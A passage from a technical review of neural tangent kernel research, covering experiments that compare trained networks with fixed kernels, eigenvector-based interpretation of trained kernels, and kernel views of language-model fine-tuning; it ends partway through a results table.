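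A settled kernel can also start changing again when the training data change. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to classify the sentiment of tweets. BERT's NTK was too large for them to compute, so they tracked the kernel formed by its last hidden layer, which describes training only the output weights. Within a few epochs, this kernel's leading eigenvalue fell and then rose, while its leading eigenvector became more aligned with the new labels.

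## Experiments that compare trained networks with their fixed kernels

Tracking a kernel during training shows how far it moves, but not how much the movement matters. A more direct test is to compare the trained network with a second model whose kernel stays frozen at its starting value. This tests whether the frozen kernel reaches the network's accuracy, and whether it puts tasks, or the parts of one task, in the right order of difficulty. A kernel could be much less accurate than the network and still rank tasks perfectly. In the experiments below, fixed kernels do better at ranking than at matching accuracy.

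### Accuracy at one dataset size

In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) compared trained networks with their infinite-width kernels on CIFAR-10 images. They used a fully connected network with 2,048 neurons per layer and two convolutional networks with 512 channels per layer. One convolutional network keeps image positions separate in its last layer ("flattened"), and the other averages over them ("pooled"). They trained all three with a small learning rate and no weight decay. The table gives test accuracy.

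| Architecture | One network | Average of 64 networks | Infinite-width NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 48% | 58% | 58% |
| Convolutional, flattened | 57% | 67% | 67% |
| Convolutional, pooled | 80% | 84% | 77% |

The kernel is more accurate than a single network in two of the three rows, but averaging the outputs of 64 networks removes the gap in both. Those networks therefore lost accuracy mainly because part of their random starting function survives training. Subtracting the fully connected network's initial output raised its accuracy from 48% to 53%. Only the pooled network did better than its kernel, but rescaling the images to even out the variance of their principal components brought the kernel to 83%, against 85% for the network.

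Weight decay and early stopping, both ordinary training practices, can reverse the result. With the weights scaled as in NTK theory, the flattened network reached 61% without them and 76% with both, compared with the kernel's 67%. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, whereas regularising the kernel pulls them towards their starting values, so the two methods no longer approach the same function.

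The frozen kernel's accuracy also depends on how one computes it. Lee and colleagues solved the regression for the infinite-width kernel exactly. When they instead linearised the pooled network and trained it by gradient descent, its training accuracy was still below 90% after more than 10 million steps, and its test accuracy was about 70%. Pooling spreads the kernel's eigenvalues out by a further factor of about 1,024, the number of pixels, so gradient descent barely learns the modes with small eigenvalues. At around 10,000 images, rounding errors in single-precision arithmetic also swamp the pooled kernel's small eigenvalues, so the lowest computed eigenvectors are mostly noise.

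Similar accuracy is weak evidence that a network works like its NTK. Lee and colleagues found that a different fixed kernel, which describes training only the output layer, was usually slightly more accurate than the NTK on the same architecture.

### How error falls as data grow

Whether a trained network or its fixed kernel has lower test error can depend on the dataset size, so Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) compared whole learning curves in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*. Test error often falls roughly as $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of samples, and a larger $\beta$ means that error falls faster as $n$ grows.

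The main task was telling dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m with a small convolutional network. The network and its kernels used the same scaling, optimiser and stopping rule, so that all the models would agree at infinite width.

| Model | Exponent $\beta$ | Error falls by this factor with 100 times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | 4.1 |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 2.7 |
| Initial empirical NTK | 0.185 | 2.3 |

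The network kept its lead under every moderate change tested. Tripling the learning rate gave an exponent of 0.333, and dividing it by ten gave 0.262. Full-batch gradient descent gave 0.294. The exponent was 0.276 for networks a quarter as wide and 0.279 for networks 16 times as wide.

Because a network approaches its infinite-width kernel as it widens, extreme width should hurt its performance. With 4,000 training images, the network's error first fell with width and then rose towards the kernel's error. The rise was clearer on a second task, deciding whether a photographed house number is odd or even, where it was feasible to train wider networks. The network's empirical kernel, by contrast, improves with width.

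Vyas and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that a kernel taken from a trained network can close the gap with the network if the network and the kernel regression use the same number of samples. But a kernel taken from a network trained on 16,000 images and then frozen had an exponent of only 0.103, and one from 64,000 images had 0.097. The 64,000-image kernel was still more accurate than the 16,000-image one. Its exponent can be low because a kernel that already contains much of the answer gains less from new samples. Kernels from larger training sets kept improving, up to about a million images. The network's learning curve therefore corresponds to a different kernel, with different eigenmodes, at each dataset size.

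The same experiments complicate the finding that the kernel changes fast for a few epochs and then settles. Vyas and colleagues extracted the kernel at many points in training, fitted each one to the full training set, and plotted its test error against training time on log-log axes. For the first 140 batches, about half an epoch, the kernel hardly changed and the network behaved like its initial kernel. After that, the error fell along a straight line until the network had fitted over 95% of the training set. They regard this as compatible with the earlier measurements. An error that falls as $t^{-0.3}$, for example, drops by 19% between epochs 1 and 2 but by only 1% between epochs 30 and 31, so the kernel seems to settle if we measure progress per epoch, even though the error keeps falling by the same percentage with each doubling of training time.

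### How far practical widths are from the kernel limit

Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, asked whether networks of practical size satisfy the conditions that kernel theory needs. They took their test from a theorem about natural gradient descent, a method that rescales each step so that slow modes shrink as fast as leading ones. Let $J(\theta)$ be the matrix of the network's gradients on the training inputs, so that $K=JJ^\top$, and let $\lambda_{\min}$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel. The theorem requires $\lambda_{\min}>0$ and

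$$\|J(\theta)-J(\theta_0)\|\le\frac{C}{3}\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}\quad\text{with } C\le\tfrac12,$$

for all weights $\theta$ within a distance $3\|e(0)\|/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}$ of the start $\theta_0$, where $e(0)$ is the initial residual.

On 16 synthetic data points, a ReLU network with one hidden layer met the first requirement at widths of about 500 and above. It did not meet the second at any width tested, up to 10 million neurons. Theoretically, the change in $J$ shrinks only as $m^{-1/6}$ with width $m$, so halving it takes 64 times as many neurons. A ten-layer residual network on 400 CIFAR-10 images missed the threshold by many orders of magnitude, and adding images widened the gap.

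The result from Wenger and colleagues is strong evidence against one use of the theory, but their test is very strict. Reducing $\lambda_{\min}$ by a factor of 100 makes the region of weights ten times as wide and the permitted change a tenth as large, so the outcome depends on the slowest mode. The leading modes may still follow the kernel closely, as in Bowman and Montúfar's bounds. Wenger and colleagues also drew weights at random from the edge of the region, and training does not necessarily reach those weights.

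They saw similar failures in two other proposed practical uses of kernel theory, estimating a network's uncertainty and predicting how much it forgets when it learns a new task. All their networks used the NTK scaling, so the results do not cover infinitely wide networks that learn features.

### Ranking tasks built from the kernel's eigenvectors

Tasks that are hard for a fixed kernel can also be hard for a network far from the kernel limit. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) tested this in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, using tasks whose difficulty for the kernel was known in advance. They computed the initial kernel on all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images and took its eigenvectors in order of decreasing eigenvalue. Each eigenvector defined a task in which an image's label was the sign ($+1$ or $-1$) of its entry in that eigenvector. They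 trained a small fully connected network, a small convolutional network (LeNet) and an 18-layer residual network (ResNet18) on these tasks, along with the linearised version of each.

Test accuracy fell as the eigenvalue shrank, for both the networks and their linearisations. The networks also took longer to fit eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues, and their weights moved further. The ranking held both with the Adam optimiser and on MNIST digits.

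Each task's labels are the signs of an eigenvector, so they match the eigenmode only partly. Their overlap with the eigenvector is about 0.78, which means roughly 60% of the labels' squared length lies along the intended mode. Some of each task's difficulty must come from the other 40%.

On the CIFAR-10 tasks, the networks ranked the eigenvectors as the kernel did but learned them much less well. For the 400th eigenvector, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report these test accuracies:

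| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet18, linearised at its starting weights | 92.8% |
| ResNet18 | 64.7% |
| Linear model with the trained ResNet18's kernel | 57.8% |

The network and the two linear models were trained on the same labels, and the linear models differ only in their kernel. The trained kernel fits the training labels much faster than the initial one but generalises far worse, so feature learning hurts the network here. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that the damage happens within a few epochs.

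This comparison favours the kernel, since its own eigenvectors define the tasks. In a second family of tasks, the label was the sign of a linear function $v\cdot x$, and the directions $v$ were ordered by how strongly the initial kernel responds to them. Again the convolutional networks did better on the directions that the kernel ranked higher, but this time they were much more accurate than their linearisations, whereas in the first family they were less accurate. On labels with a real meaning (the first five CIFAR-10 classes against the other five), the larger networks did better than their linearisations, but mostly when they had many training images.

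Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues rank targets that are not single eigenvectors by their alignment $\alpha(f)=\sum_j\lambda_jc_j^2$, where $c_j$ is the target's coefficient on mode $j$. The standard measure of difficulty in kernel theory is $\sum_j c_j^2/\lambda_j$, which is hard to estimate because the smallest eigenvalues dominate it. They prove that this sum is at least $1/\alpha(f)$ for a target of unit size, so a target with low alignment must be hard, but one with high alignment can still be hard. Suppose one target lies half in a mode with eigenvalue 1 and half in a mode with eigenvalue 0.0001, while another lies entirely in a mode with eigenvalue 0.4. The first target has the higher alignment, 0.5 compared with 0.4, but its difficulty is about 5,000, compared with 2.5 for the second.

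The ranking may persist despite large changes in the kernel partly because the kernel changes mostly in one direction. After LeNet had learned the 500th eigenvector, the kernel's alignment with that eigenvector had risen far more than its alignment with any of the other first thousand. Those other alignments had all risen too, but their sizes relative to one another had hardly changed. A kernel that changes in this way keeps its old ranking of everything except the function the network is learning. When that function has several parts, the favoured direction presumably combines them in proportion to their size in the target, which could change their order.

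### Hermite polynomials of real images

Karkada and colleagues trained one wide network per Hermite polynomial and found learning times proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$. This is the most precise evidence that the initial ordering survives feature learning. A fixed kernel predicts the same order but the wrong learning times.

The networks trained on a fresh batch of 1,024 inputs at every step until a moving average of the error was low enough. They measured learning time as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. High-degree polynomials vary a lot from batch to batch, so with too little smoothing, a single batch with unusually low error can end the measurement too early. They repeated the main runs three times and found very little variation. The eigenvalues came from the formula for an infinitely wide ReLU network, so the forecast used no measurement of the network itself.

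There were few exceptions. The constant function took unusually long to learn in the lazy runs, which Karkada and colleagues attributed to the very large learning rate. A shallower network took longer on every polynomial by about the same factor. Their only direct check that the hidden weights turn towards the target used 10-dimensional Gaussian data, but the exponent of $\tfrac12$ is itself a sign that the networks were not lazy.

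Among polynomials of the same degree, the Hermite eigenvalues differ only because the input directions have different variances. In the synthetic runs, the variance fell by a factor of about 300 from the first direction to the last. Any method that responds more strongly to high-variance directions would probably learn these polynomials in the same order. The kernel has a separate effect on the order when degrees differ, because the coefficients $c_\ell$ that weigh one degree against another depend on the activation function. Karkada and colleagues did not vary the activation function. Varying it, and checking whether the order between degrees changes as predicted, would be a sharper test of the kernel's role.

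Like the test with CIFAR-10 eigenvectors, this experiment ranks separate tasks, so it doesn't show whether unequal coefficients would change the order within a single network, as the feature ODE predicts. A follow-up could train one wide network on a sum of many Hermite polynomials of CIFAR images, with unequal coefficients, and record when it learns each polynomial.

### What small width does to the kernel

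Being narrow can make a network's kernel worse than the infinite-width kernel, even if the network learns no features. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) isolated this effect in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*.

"Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths at Realistic Scales" trained networks of different widths on fresh data throughout, using µP, the scaling that preserves feature learning at any width. Loss curves stopped depending on width at around 128 channels for residual networks on CIFAR-5m, about 512 on ImageNet, and about 4,000 neurons for a transformer on Wikipedia text. Above those sizes, the networks also agreed on individual test points. Narrower networks followed the same curve at first and then fell behind. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks helped a little, but the average still did worse than one wide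 network, so random variation between starting weights can't explain the whole gap.

To find what else could make narrow networks slower, they trained three-layer networks in the lazy regime to learn a quadratic polynomial on a sphere in five dimensions. They averaged the kernel over many random initializations and computed its eigenvalues and eigenvectors. A narrow network could be slower because its eigenvalues are smaller or because more of the target lies in slow modes. The eigenvalues were nearly the same at every width, but the narrow networks had different eigenvectors, and more of the target lay along those with small eigenvalues.

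A small shift of this kind can matter a lot late in training. For a kernel with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, 0.8% of the loss remains at time 10 if 1% of the target's squared length lies in the slow mode, and 4.1% remains if 5% lies there. A plot of the eigenvalues would not show this difference.

Vyas and colleagues found the same pattern in the trained kernels of the residual networks on CIFAR-5m. The eigenvalues agreed closely across widths, but the wider networks' kernels had more of the labels in their leading modes and so would have learned the labels slightly faster. Strong feature learning reduced the effect in the small networks.

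A forecast for a narrow network needs that network's eigenvectors as well as its spectrum. Correcting the infinite-width theory with a term proportional to one over the width may not be enough either. After long training on ImageNet and Wikipedia text, the extra loss of narrow networks fell as a power law in width, but the exponent differed between tasks and was far from the 1 that such corrections give.

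### Larger changes in the kernel and better features

A large change in the kernel doesn't necessarily mean that the network has learned something useful. The ResNet18 that fell to 64.7% is a counterexample, and Göring, London and colleagues (2025) make the general case in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*. They separate the *strength* of feature learning, or how much the representation changed, from its *quality*, which they measure as the NTK's test error minus the network's.

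The gap between the trained network and its fixed kernel varied a lot between tasks. On staircase functions, and on functions that depend on a few hidden directions in the input, the network's error dropped orders of magnitude below the kernel's after about 1,000 samples. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network and its kernel had similar learning curves up to about 10,000 samples.

To test whether stronger feature learning goes with better features, Göring and colleagues trained the same networks on true labels and on randomly shuffled ones. Shuffled labels contain nothing that could generalise, so a measure of useful features should differ between the two cases. They measured strength by a normalised distance between the initial and trained kernels. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, this distance was about the same for true and shuffled labels. For a fully connected network on staircase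 functions, true labels produced a larger distance from about 3,000 samples, but multiplying the network's output by 100 removed the difference and left the test error almost unchanged. A large enough output scale would make the network lazy and bring its error to the kernel's, but over the range tested, the kernel distance and the test error were unrelated.

A second measure is the number of eigenfunctions of the last hidden layer's kernel, after training, needed to account for 95% of the network's output. Researchers often take a small number as a sign of strong feature learning. This count, too, did not distinguish networks trained on true labels from those trained on shuffled ones, on either CIFAR-10 or staircase functions. A trained kernel can therefore have a few dominant modes that align with the network's output even when the network has only memorised noise.

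The initial kernel was more useful for predicting where a fixed kernel would do well. Göring and colleagues computed how much of each target lies in the initial kernel's leading modes. This share was high for CIFAR-10 and low for the staircase functions, and it correctly predicted which task the NTK would generalise on. It does not predict how well the network will do, because a low share can mean either that the network would gain a lot from learning features or that the target is hard for both the network and the fixed kernel.

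## Eigenvectors of the trained kernel as a way to read what a network learned

Besides using the kernel to approximate a network or predict its training, some researchers want to use it to identify which features a trained network uses. Training reshapes the kernel, so the leading eigenvectors of the trained kernel are natural candidates for these features. The shuffled-label experiments give a reason for caution, because there a few modes that matched the output could dominate the kernel even though the network had only memorised noise.

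### Lin's procedure

Lin starts from a conjecture, the empirical NTK hypothesis. It holds that a trained network computes roughly the function that kernel regression with its own trained kernel would give,

$$f(x)\approx k(x)^\top K^{-1}y .$$

Silent alignment is one case where the eigenvectors of the trained kernel reveal what the network learned, but nobody knows in general when they do. If they do and the eigenvalues fall off steeply, the leading eigenvectors alone should nearly reproduce the learned function.

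The procedure is to compute the trained kernel on a dataset, sort its eigenvalues and look for a sudden large drop, which Lin calls a cliff. A cliff can be defined as a gap more than twice the average of the gaps on either side. The eigenvectors above the cliff are the candidate features. To check one, Lin lists the value of a known feature on every data point and takes the cosine similarity between that list and the eigenvector. To compare a group of eigenvectors with a family of features, Lin takes perpendicular unit vectors spanning each and adds up the squared inner products between the two sets. For a perfect match, the sum equals the dimension of the feature family.

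So the check requires a list of known features. Lin used three small networks whose features other researchers had worked out. None of them trains in the lazy regime, and one doesn't use the squared loss, so Lin treats the regression formula only as motivation.

### Fifty features in an autoencoder

An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input, and this one must first compress the input into a smaller hidden layer. The input has 50 entries, each an independent feature that is often zero, and the hidden layer has 10 or 40 neurons. When the features are rarely nonzero, the network can store more of them than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. The loss weights the error on feature $i$ by $0.8^i$, so errors on later features count less.

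Lin trained on 500 points and stacked all 50 outputs into one kernel matrix. Its eigenvalues dropped sharply in two places. One drop came after the 50th eigenvalue in every setting tested. The other came at the index equal to the number of features the network could reconstruct.

To match individual eigenvectors to features, Lin had to multiply the gradients of output $i$ by $0.8^{i\beta/2}$, because kernel theory assumes an unweighted loss. Setting $\beta=1$ reproduces the loss's weighting, and the leading eigenvectors then match only the important features. With $\beta=0.3$, they match nearly all 50 features one to one, with or without superposition. The adjustment shrinks the last feature's part of the kernel relative to the first by a factor of about 56,000 at $\beta=1$ and about 27 at $\beta=0.3$. Lin rightly points out that the weighting in this toy problem was arbitrary, but someone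 without the list of features would have had no way to choose 0.3.

The match is limited evidence of what the network learned. The autoencoder's target for output $i$ is feature $i$ itself, so each "feature vector" is also part of the target. Also, when the features are often active, a network with 10 hidden neurons reconstructs only about 10 of the 50, yet all 50 appear among the leading eigenvectors, so an eigenvector can match a feature that the network fails to output. The cliff at the number of reconstructed features is the more informative one.

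### Modular addition, and modes that precede training

The next network adds two numbers $a$ and $b$ modulo 29. It takes each number as a one-hot vector of length 29 and has 512 hidden neurons that square their input. Lin trained it on 70% of the 841 possible pairs. It fitted those pairs first, then suddenly began to generalise around epoch 90.

The trained kernel's eigenvalues drop sharply in two places, each at the end of a group of 56 modes. Lin compared the groups with four families of waves: the sines and cosines of $2\pi k a/29$, and the same for $b$, $a+b$ and $a-b$. Each family has 28 waves, a sine and a cosine for each frequency $k$ from 1 to 14. The leading group scored 27.54 out of 28 on the waves in $a$, and it also contains the waves in $b$. The other group scored 26.53 on the waves in $a+b$ and also contains the waves in $a-b$. Random directions scored about 1.8.

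The sum-and-difference group forms a cliff only when the network starts to generalise, and Lin saw the same for addition modulo 19, 23 and 31. The group for $a$ and $b$ separately is present before training starts.

The reason is in the data. Let $m$ be the number of entries that two pairs share: 2 if they are the same pair, 1 if they agree in $a$ only or in $b$ only, and 0 otherwise. Pairs that share no entry use different first-layer weights, so the first layer's part of the kernel contains a factor $m$. With random weights, the inputs to the hidden neurons are also correlated in proportion to $m$. Averaged over starting weights, this part of the kernel is therefore proportional to $m^2$, and its eigenvalues follow by counting. Take a function $g(a)$ that averages to zero. The pair itself contributes $4g(a)$, the 28 other pairs with the same $a$ contribute $28g(a)$, and the 28 pairs that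 share only $b$ contribute $-g(a)$, for a total of $31g(a)$. The full spectrum, up to an overall constant, is:

| Functions of $(a,b)$ | Number of modes | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 60 |
| Functions of $a$ alone or of $b$ alone, with average zero | 56 | 31 |
| All others | 784 | 2 |

The table shows that the untrained kernel's 56 modes describe how the inputs are encoded. This is a weaker claim than Lin's suggestion that one could perhaps have predicted the network's use of waves from that kernel. The untrained kernel doesn't depend on the labels, so the same modes would be there if the task were multiplication or the answers were random.

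The correct output for each answer is a function of $a+b$. Apart from its average, it lies entirely in the span of the 784 modes with eigenvalue 2, at the bottom of the initial kernel's spectrum. Nothing in the initial kernel separates functions of $a+b$ from the rest of those modes, so training produced the cliff that appears around epoch 90.

### Equal eigenvalues and the choice of basis

When several modes share an eigenvalue, any rotation of them is an equally valid set of eigenvectors. The 56 modes in the leading group have almost exactly equal eigenvalues, so the eigenvectors a computer returns are arbitrary mixtures of those modes, and Lin found no one-to-one match between the eigenvectors and the waves.

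Lin added another criterion, smoothness, to choose a basis. The score for a function on the $(a,b)$ grid is the sum of squared differences between neighbours in the $a$ direction. It is zero for functions of $b$ alone and increases with frequency for waves in $a$. Sorting the group by this score separates the two families, and sorting the functions of $b$ by the matching score in the $b$ direction separates them by frequency. The resulting vectors match the waves one to one. The same method along the diagonals of the grid roughly sorts the sum-and-difference group, though it mixes a few of the smoothest waves in $a+b$ with waves in $a-b$.

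The eigenvectors identify the combinations $a+b$ and $a-b$, but the evidence that this network uses waves comes from its weights, which researchers had already decoded. The functions of $a$ with average zero form a 28-dimensional space, and the 28 waves span it. A score near 28 therefore shows that the group contains functions of $a$, but any other basis of that space would score just as high. The smoothness criterion picks out waves because it treats 7 and 8 as neighbours, and it would do the same with the untrained kernel.

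The target depends only on $a+b$, so the $a-b$ modes must come from the way the network computes the answer. Squaring the sum of a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$ produces their product, which splits into a wave in $a+b$ and a wave in $a-b$.

Lin also tried to interpret eigenvectors without a list of features. Lin started from a random input and changed it step by step to raise its score on one of the sorted eigenvectors. For the vector that matched the wave of frequency $k$ in $b$, the input ended up with $k$ peaks in the half that encodes $b$. Someone who didn't know the answer could have recognised a wave from those peaks, but only after the smoothness criterion had produced the right vector.

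### A transformer that chooses its own frequencies

The third test is harder to pass by accident, because a one-layer transformer trained on the same addition problem uses only a few frequencies, which differ from one random start to the next. In the run that Lin analysed in most detail, the frequencies were 1 and 12. Each frequency gives two waves, so a score of 4 here means that the eigenvectors match those particular four waves out of the 28.

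Lin computed a separate kernel for each layer's weights because the layers' eigenvalues differ by orders of magnitude. In the attention layer and in both weight matrices of the fully connected layer, the top five eigenvectors scored between 3.86 and 3.90 on waves that add a term in $a$ to the same term in $b$. In the final layer, which turns the hidden state into answers, the top five eigenvectors scored 3.97 on waves in $a+b$. Random directions scored at most 0.16.

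For the final layer, this kernel is the table of inner products between hidden states on different inputs. Its eigenvectors are the principal components of the hidden states (without subtracting the mean), and the same holds for the output weights of the fully connected layer. In both cases, the kernel analysis reduces to a standard method that needs no gradients, so it can add something only in the earlier layers.

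Four more random starts gave weaker results. The networks used two to four frequencies and reached test accuracies between 67% and 100%. In the attention layer, the leading eigenvectors scored 6.65 out of 8, 5.03 out of 8, 3.73 out of 4 and 4.65 out of 6. The network with the lowest accuracy also had the lowest score relative to its maximum. The spectra generally had no sharp cliff, and Lin suspects that these networks had not finished training. Without a cliff, an analyst cannot tell from the spectrum how many eigenvectors to keep, so Lin relied on the known number of frequencies.

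### Does the trained kernel only repeat the answer?

The one-neuron example had a trained kernel whose leading eigenvector was the target itself. There is a general reason for this. Suppose the last layer is linear, so that the output is $f(x)=\sum_k a_k\phi_k(x)$, where $\phi_k$ is the activation of hidden neuron $k$. The gradient with respect to $a_k$ is $\phi_k(x)$, so the kernel includes the inner products of the hidden activations, plus non-negative contributions from the other layers. If $c_i$ is the component of the current outputs along eigenvector $v_i$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

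$$c_i^2\;\le\;\lambda_i\,\|a\|^2 .$$

A large component in the output therefore requires a large eigenvalue, unless the output weights are large. In the one-neuron example $c^2=20$ and $\|a\|^2=4$, so the eigenvalue along the output had to be at least 5, and it was 9. The inequality holds for any labels, including random ones. Once the modular-addition network outputs the right answers with moderate weights, functions of $a+b$ must have substantial eigenvalues, so finding them confirms what the outputs already showed.

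Describing a finished network is a different aim from predicting its training, and a description can draw on everything the network contains. But the description is useful only where it adds information beyond the network's outputs. The $a-b$ modes and the transformer's attention layer both provide such information.

In another case, the kernel may have started to change before the network's accuracy improved. Lin found that the eigenvectors of the sum-and-difference group were turning towards their final directions well before epoch 90, while accuracy on unseen pairs was still low. Only the eigenvalues jumped, and until the cliff forms, the spectrum doesn't show which 56 eigenvectors to inspect. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, so the outputs on unseen pairs may have been improving gradually too.

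*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) raises a different objection, that Lin's results show that features move but not what moves them. It derives an equation in which the remaining error drives changes in the parts of the kernel that line up with the task.

Kernel regression with the trained kernel can outperform the network. *Training NTK to Generalize with KARE* (Schwab, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) considers a network whose kernel has settled by some time $T$. Training after $T$ adds a kernel regression, fitted to the remaining error, to the network's function at $T$. Several earlier studies had found that dropping the network's function and running the regression from zero gives about the same predictions if the ridge is re-tuned. In this paper's experiments, the regression without the network's function did better. On 1,000 samples of a function that depends on one direction out of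 ten, it beat the network in every setting. The paper concludes that the network's output is redundant once the kernel is known.

### Superconductors

Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta (2026), in *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels*, explicitly aim to describe what a network has learned. Their network uses only a material's chemical composition to predict the temperature below which it becomes superconducting. The network's average error was 2.11 kelvin, compared with 2.24 for regression with its trained kernel and 21.7 for regression with the untrained kernel.

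The last figure exaggerates the benefit of training. The network's average prediction was 17.5 kelvin, so predicting zero for every compound would have given a smaller error than the untrained kernel. A large enough ridge penalty pulls any kernel regression's predictions towards zero, so better tuning should have narrowed the gap.

On a dataset of 16,414 compounds, the trained kernel had fewer than ten very large eigenvalues. Kaplan and colleagues used the kernel to compute distances between compounds, and a two-dimensional map preserved 92% of the variance. They split the map into eight clusters, then named each one by looking at the 200 compounds nearest its centre. Several matched known families, such as the copper-based superconductors, while others were hard to name.

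The map also puts CeCoIn₅ near YbRh₂Si₂. The two share no elements, but physicists group them together because their electrons behave as if they were unusually heavy. The network was not given that information and outputs only a temperature, so a finding like this could justify the method. But it is one example, chosen after the fact. A stronger test would fix a list of such families in advance and count how often their members end up as neighbours.

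### Robust features and shortcuts

Eigenvectors can also be readable when the kernel never learned anything. In *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, Tsilivis and Kempe worked with the fixed kernels of infinitely wide networks. They split the kernel's prediction into one function per eigenvector,

$$f^{(i)}(x)=\frac{1}{\lambda_i}\,k(x)^\top v_i\,(v_i\cdot y),$$

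and treated each as a feature. They measured how well it classified new images and how well it survived an adversarial attack, a tiny change to the image that an attacker designs to cause a mistake. On pictures of cars and planes, the features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust, and some were recognisable. One seemed to follow the image's dominant colour and another its horizontal edges, across several architectures. Further down the spectrum were many features that helped to classify images but failed under attack, and these looked like noise to people. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) later supplied a proof that the top features are the more robust ones.

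Under a fixed kernel, a network therefore learns robust features first and fragile ones later. But Tsilivis and Kempe could not build a good robust classifier by keeping only the robust features. They also tracked the kernel of a finite convolutional network during adversarial training, which uses attacked images at each step. The kernel rotated further than in ordinary training but settled earlier, and its top 20 eigenvalues accounted for a larger share of the total.

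Leading modes can be shortcuts as well as robust features. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) studies shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training set but not elsewhere. In the paper's Waterbirds dataset, for example, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water, so a network can learn the background instead of the bird.

They analysed a linear network on data that form clusters. If the cluster centres $\mu_k$ are perpendicular, cluster $k$ holds a share $\pi_k$ of the data and every cluster has variance $\sigma^2$, then the direction of $\mu_k$ has

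$$\text{eigenvalue}=\sigma^2+\pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2,\qquad \text{final weight}=\frac{\pi_k\|\mu_k\|}{\sigma^2+\pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2}$$

If the cluster centres have length 1, the shares are 95% and 5%, and the variance is 0.1, the eigenvalues are 1.05 and 0.15, so the network learns the common cluster's direction seven times as fast. The final weights are 0.90 on that direction and 0.33 on the other, so the shortcut still dominates after training. With a variance of 0.001, the eigenvalues are even further apart, but the final weights are 1.00 and 0.98, nearly equal. The eigenvalue predicts how fast the network learns a shortcut, but not by itself how strongly the trained network will rely on it. Lim and colleagues note that learning speed and final reliance can even disagree when the centres have different lengths.

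They then fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on photographs of celebrities, and measured how well different labels aligned with the empirical NTK. The shortcut labels aligned better than the true labels. But they had identified the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions on test images, and a kernel aligns with its network's outputs almost by construction. In a cleaner test, the shortcut was a small patch in the corner of images of handwritten digits. Enlarging the patch from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels increased the patch label's alignment with the kernel.

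### Fine-tuning starts from a trained kernel

Using a trained kernel to explain the training that produced it may be circular, but that kernel is also the initial kernel for any further training. Engineers usually adapt a language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. If fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, the pretrained model's kernel should predict the result.

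*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) compared kernel regression using the pretrained kernel with fine-tuning on RoBERTa-base, a language model trained to fill in missing words. Kernel regression came close to the fine-tuned model on 12 of 14 classification tasks, with 16 or 64 examples per class. For movie-review sentiment with 16 examples per class, it reached 88.3% accuracy, compared with 89.0% for the fine-tuned model.

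Similar accuracy doesn't show that the kernel and the fine-tuned model learn in the same way, so Malladi and colleagues also checked two conditions. The model's linearisation had to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel's entries had to change by less than a set amount. Eight of the 14 tasks consistently met both conditions. They chose these generous thresholds by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying numbers.

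The result depended on the wording of the task. The kernel did well when a prompt turned the task into filling in a blank, such as "This is ___" after a review. Without a prompt, the gap between the kernel and fine-tuning grew to as much as 16 percentage points on tasks where it had been 3. On a question-classification task whose prompt was just a colon, the kernel reached 56.0% and fine-tuning 80.3%. The paper's theory explains this dependence on the prompt. If the pretrained model would already solve the task in the limit of infinite width, the error at the start of fine-tuning shrinks towards zero as the model gets wider, and the weights barely need to move.

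Later work relaxes the requirement that the kernel stay constant. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) studies how a training step on one example changes a language model's response to another, which to first order depends on the empirical NTK between the two. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland confirmed that the relative influence of one example on the others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning, a weaker condition than a constant kernel. That would be enough to roughly forecast the order of learning, which depends on relative speeds. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the framework to reinforcement learning, where the model's training responses change at every iteration. There the eigenmodes would shift even if the kernel function stayed fixed, because they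 also depend on the data.

*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) similarly reports that a language model's kernel changes in size during fine-tuning but keeps nearly the same direction, measured by the cosine similarity between the kernels before and after. As the one-neuron example showed, this similarity can stay close to 1 even when the leading eigenvector turns, and Wang and colleagues saw such a turn when they fine-tuned BERT.

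Two studies from 2026 take the question further. Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization*, extend the kernel theory to pretrained starting weights and link the rate at which fine-tuning improves with more data to how quickly the kernel's eigenvalues decay. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, instead force fine-tuning towards the lazy regime by adding a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA, a method that trains a small correction to each chosen weight matrix. On movie-review sentiment they found:

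| Penalty strength | Distance moved by the weights | Gap between the model's outputs and its linearisation's | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
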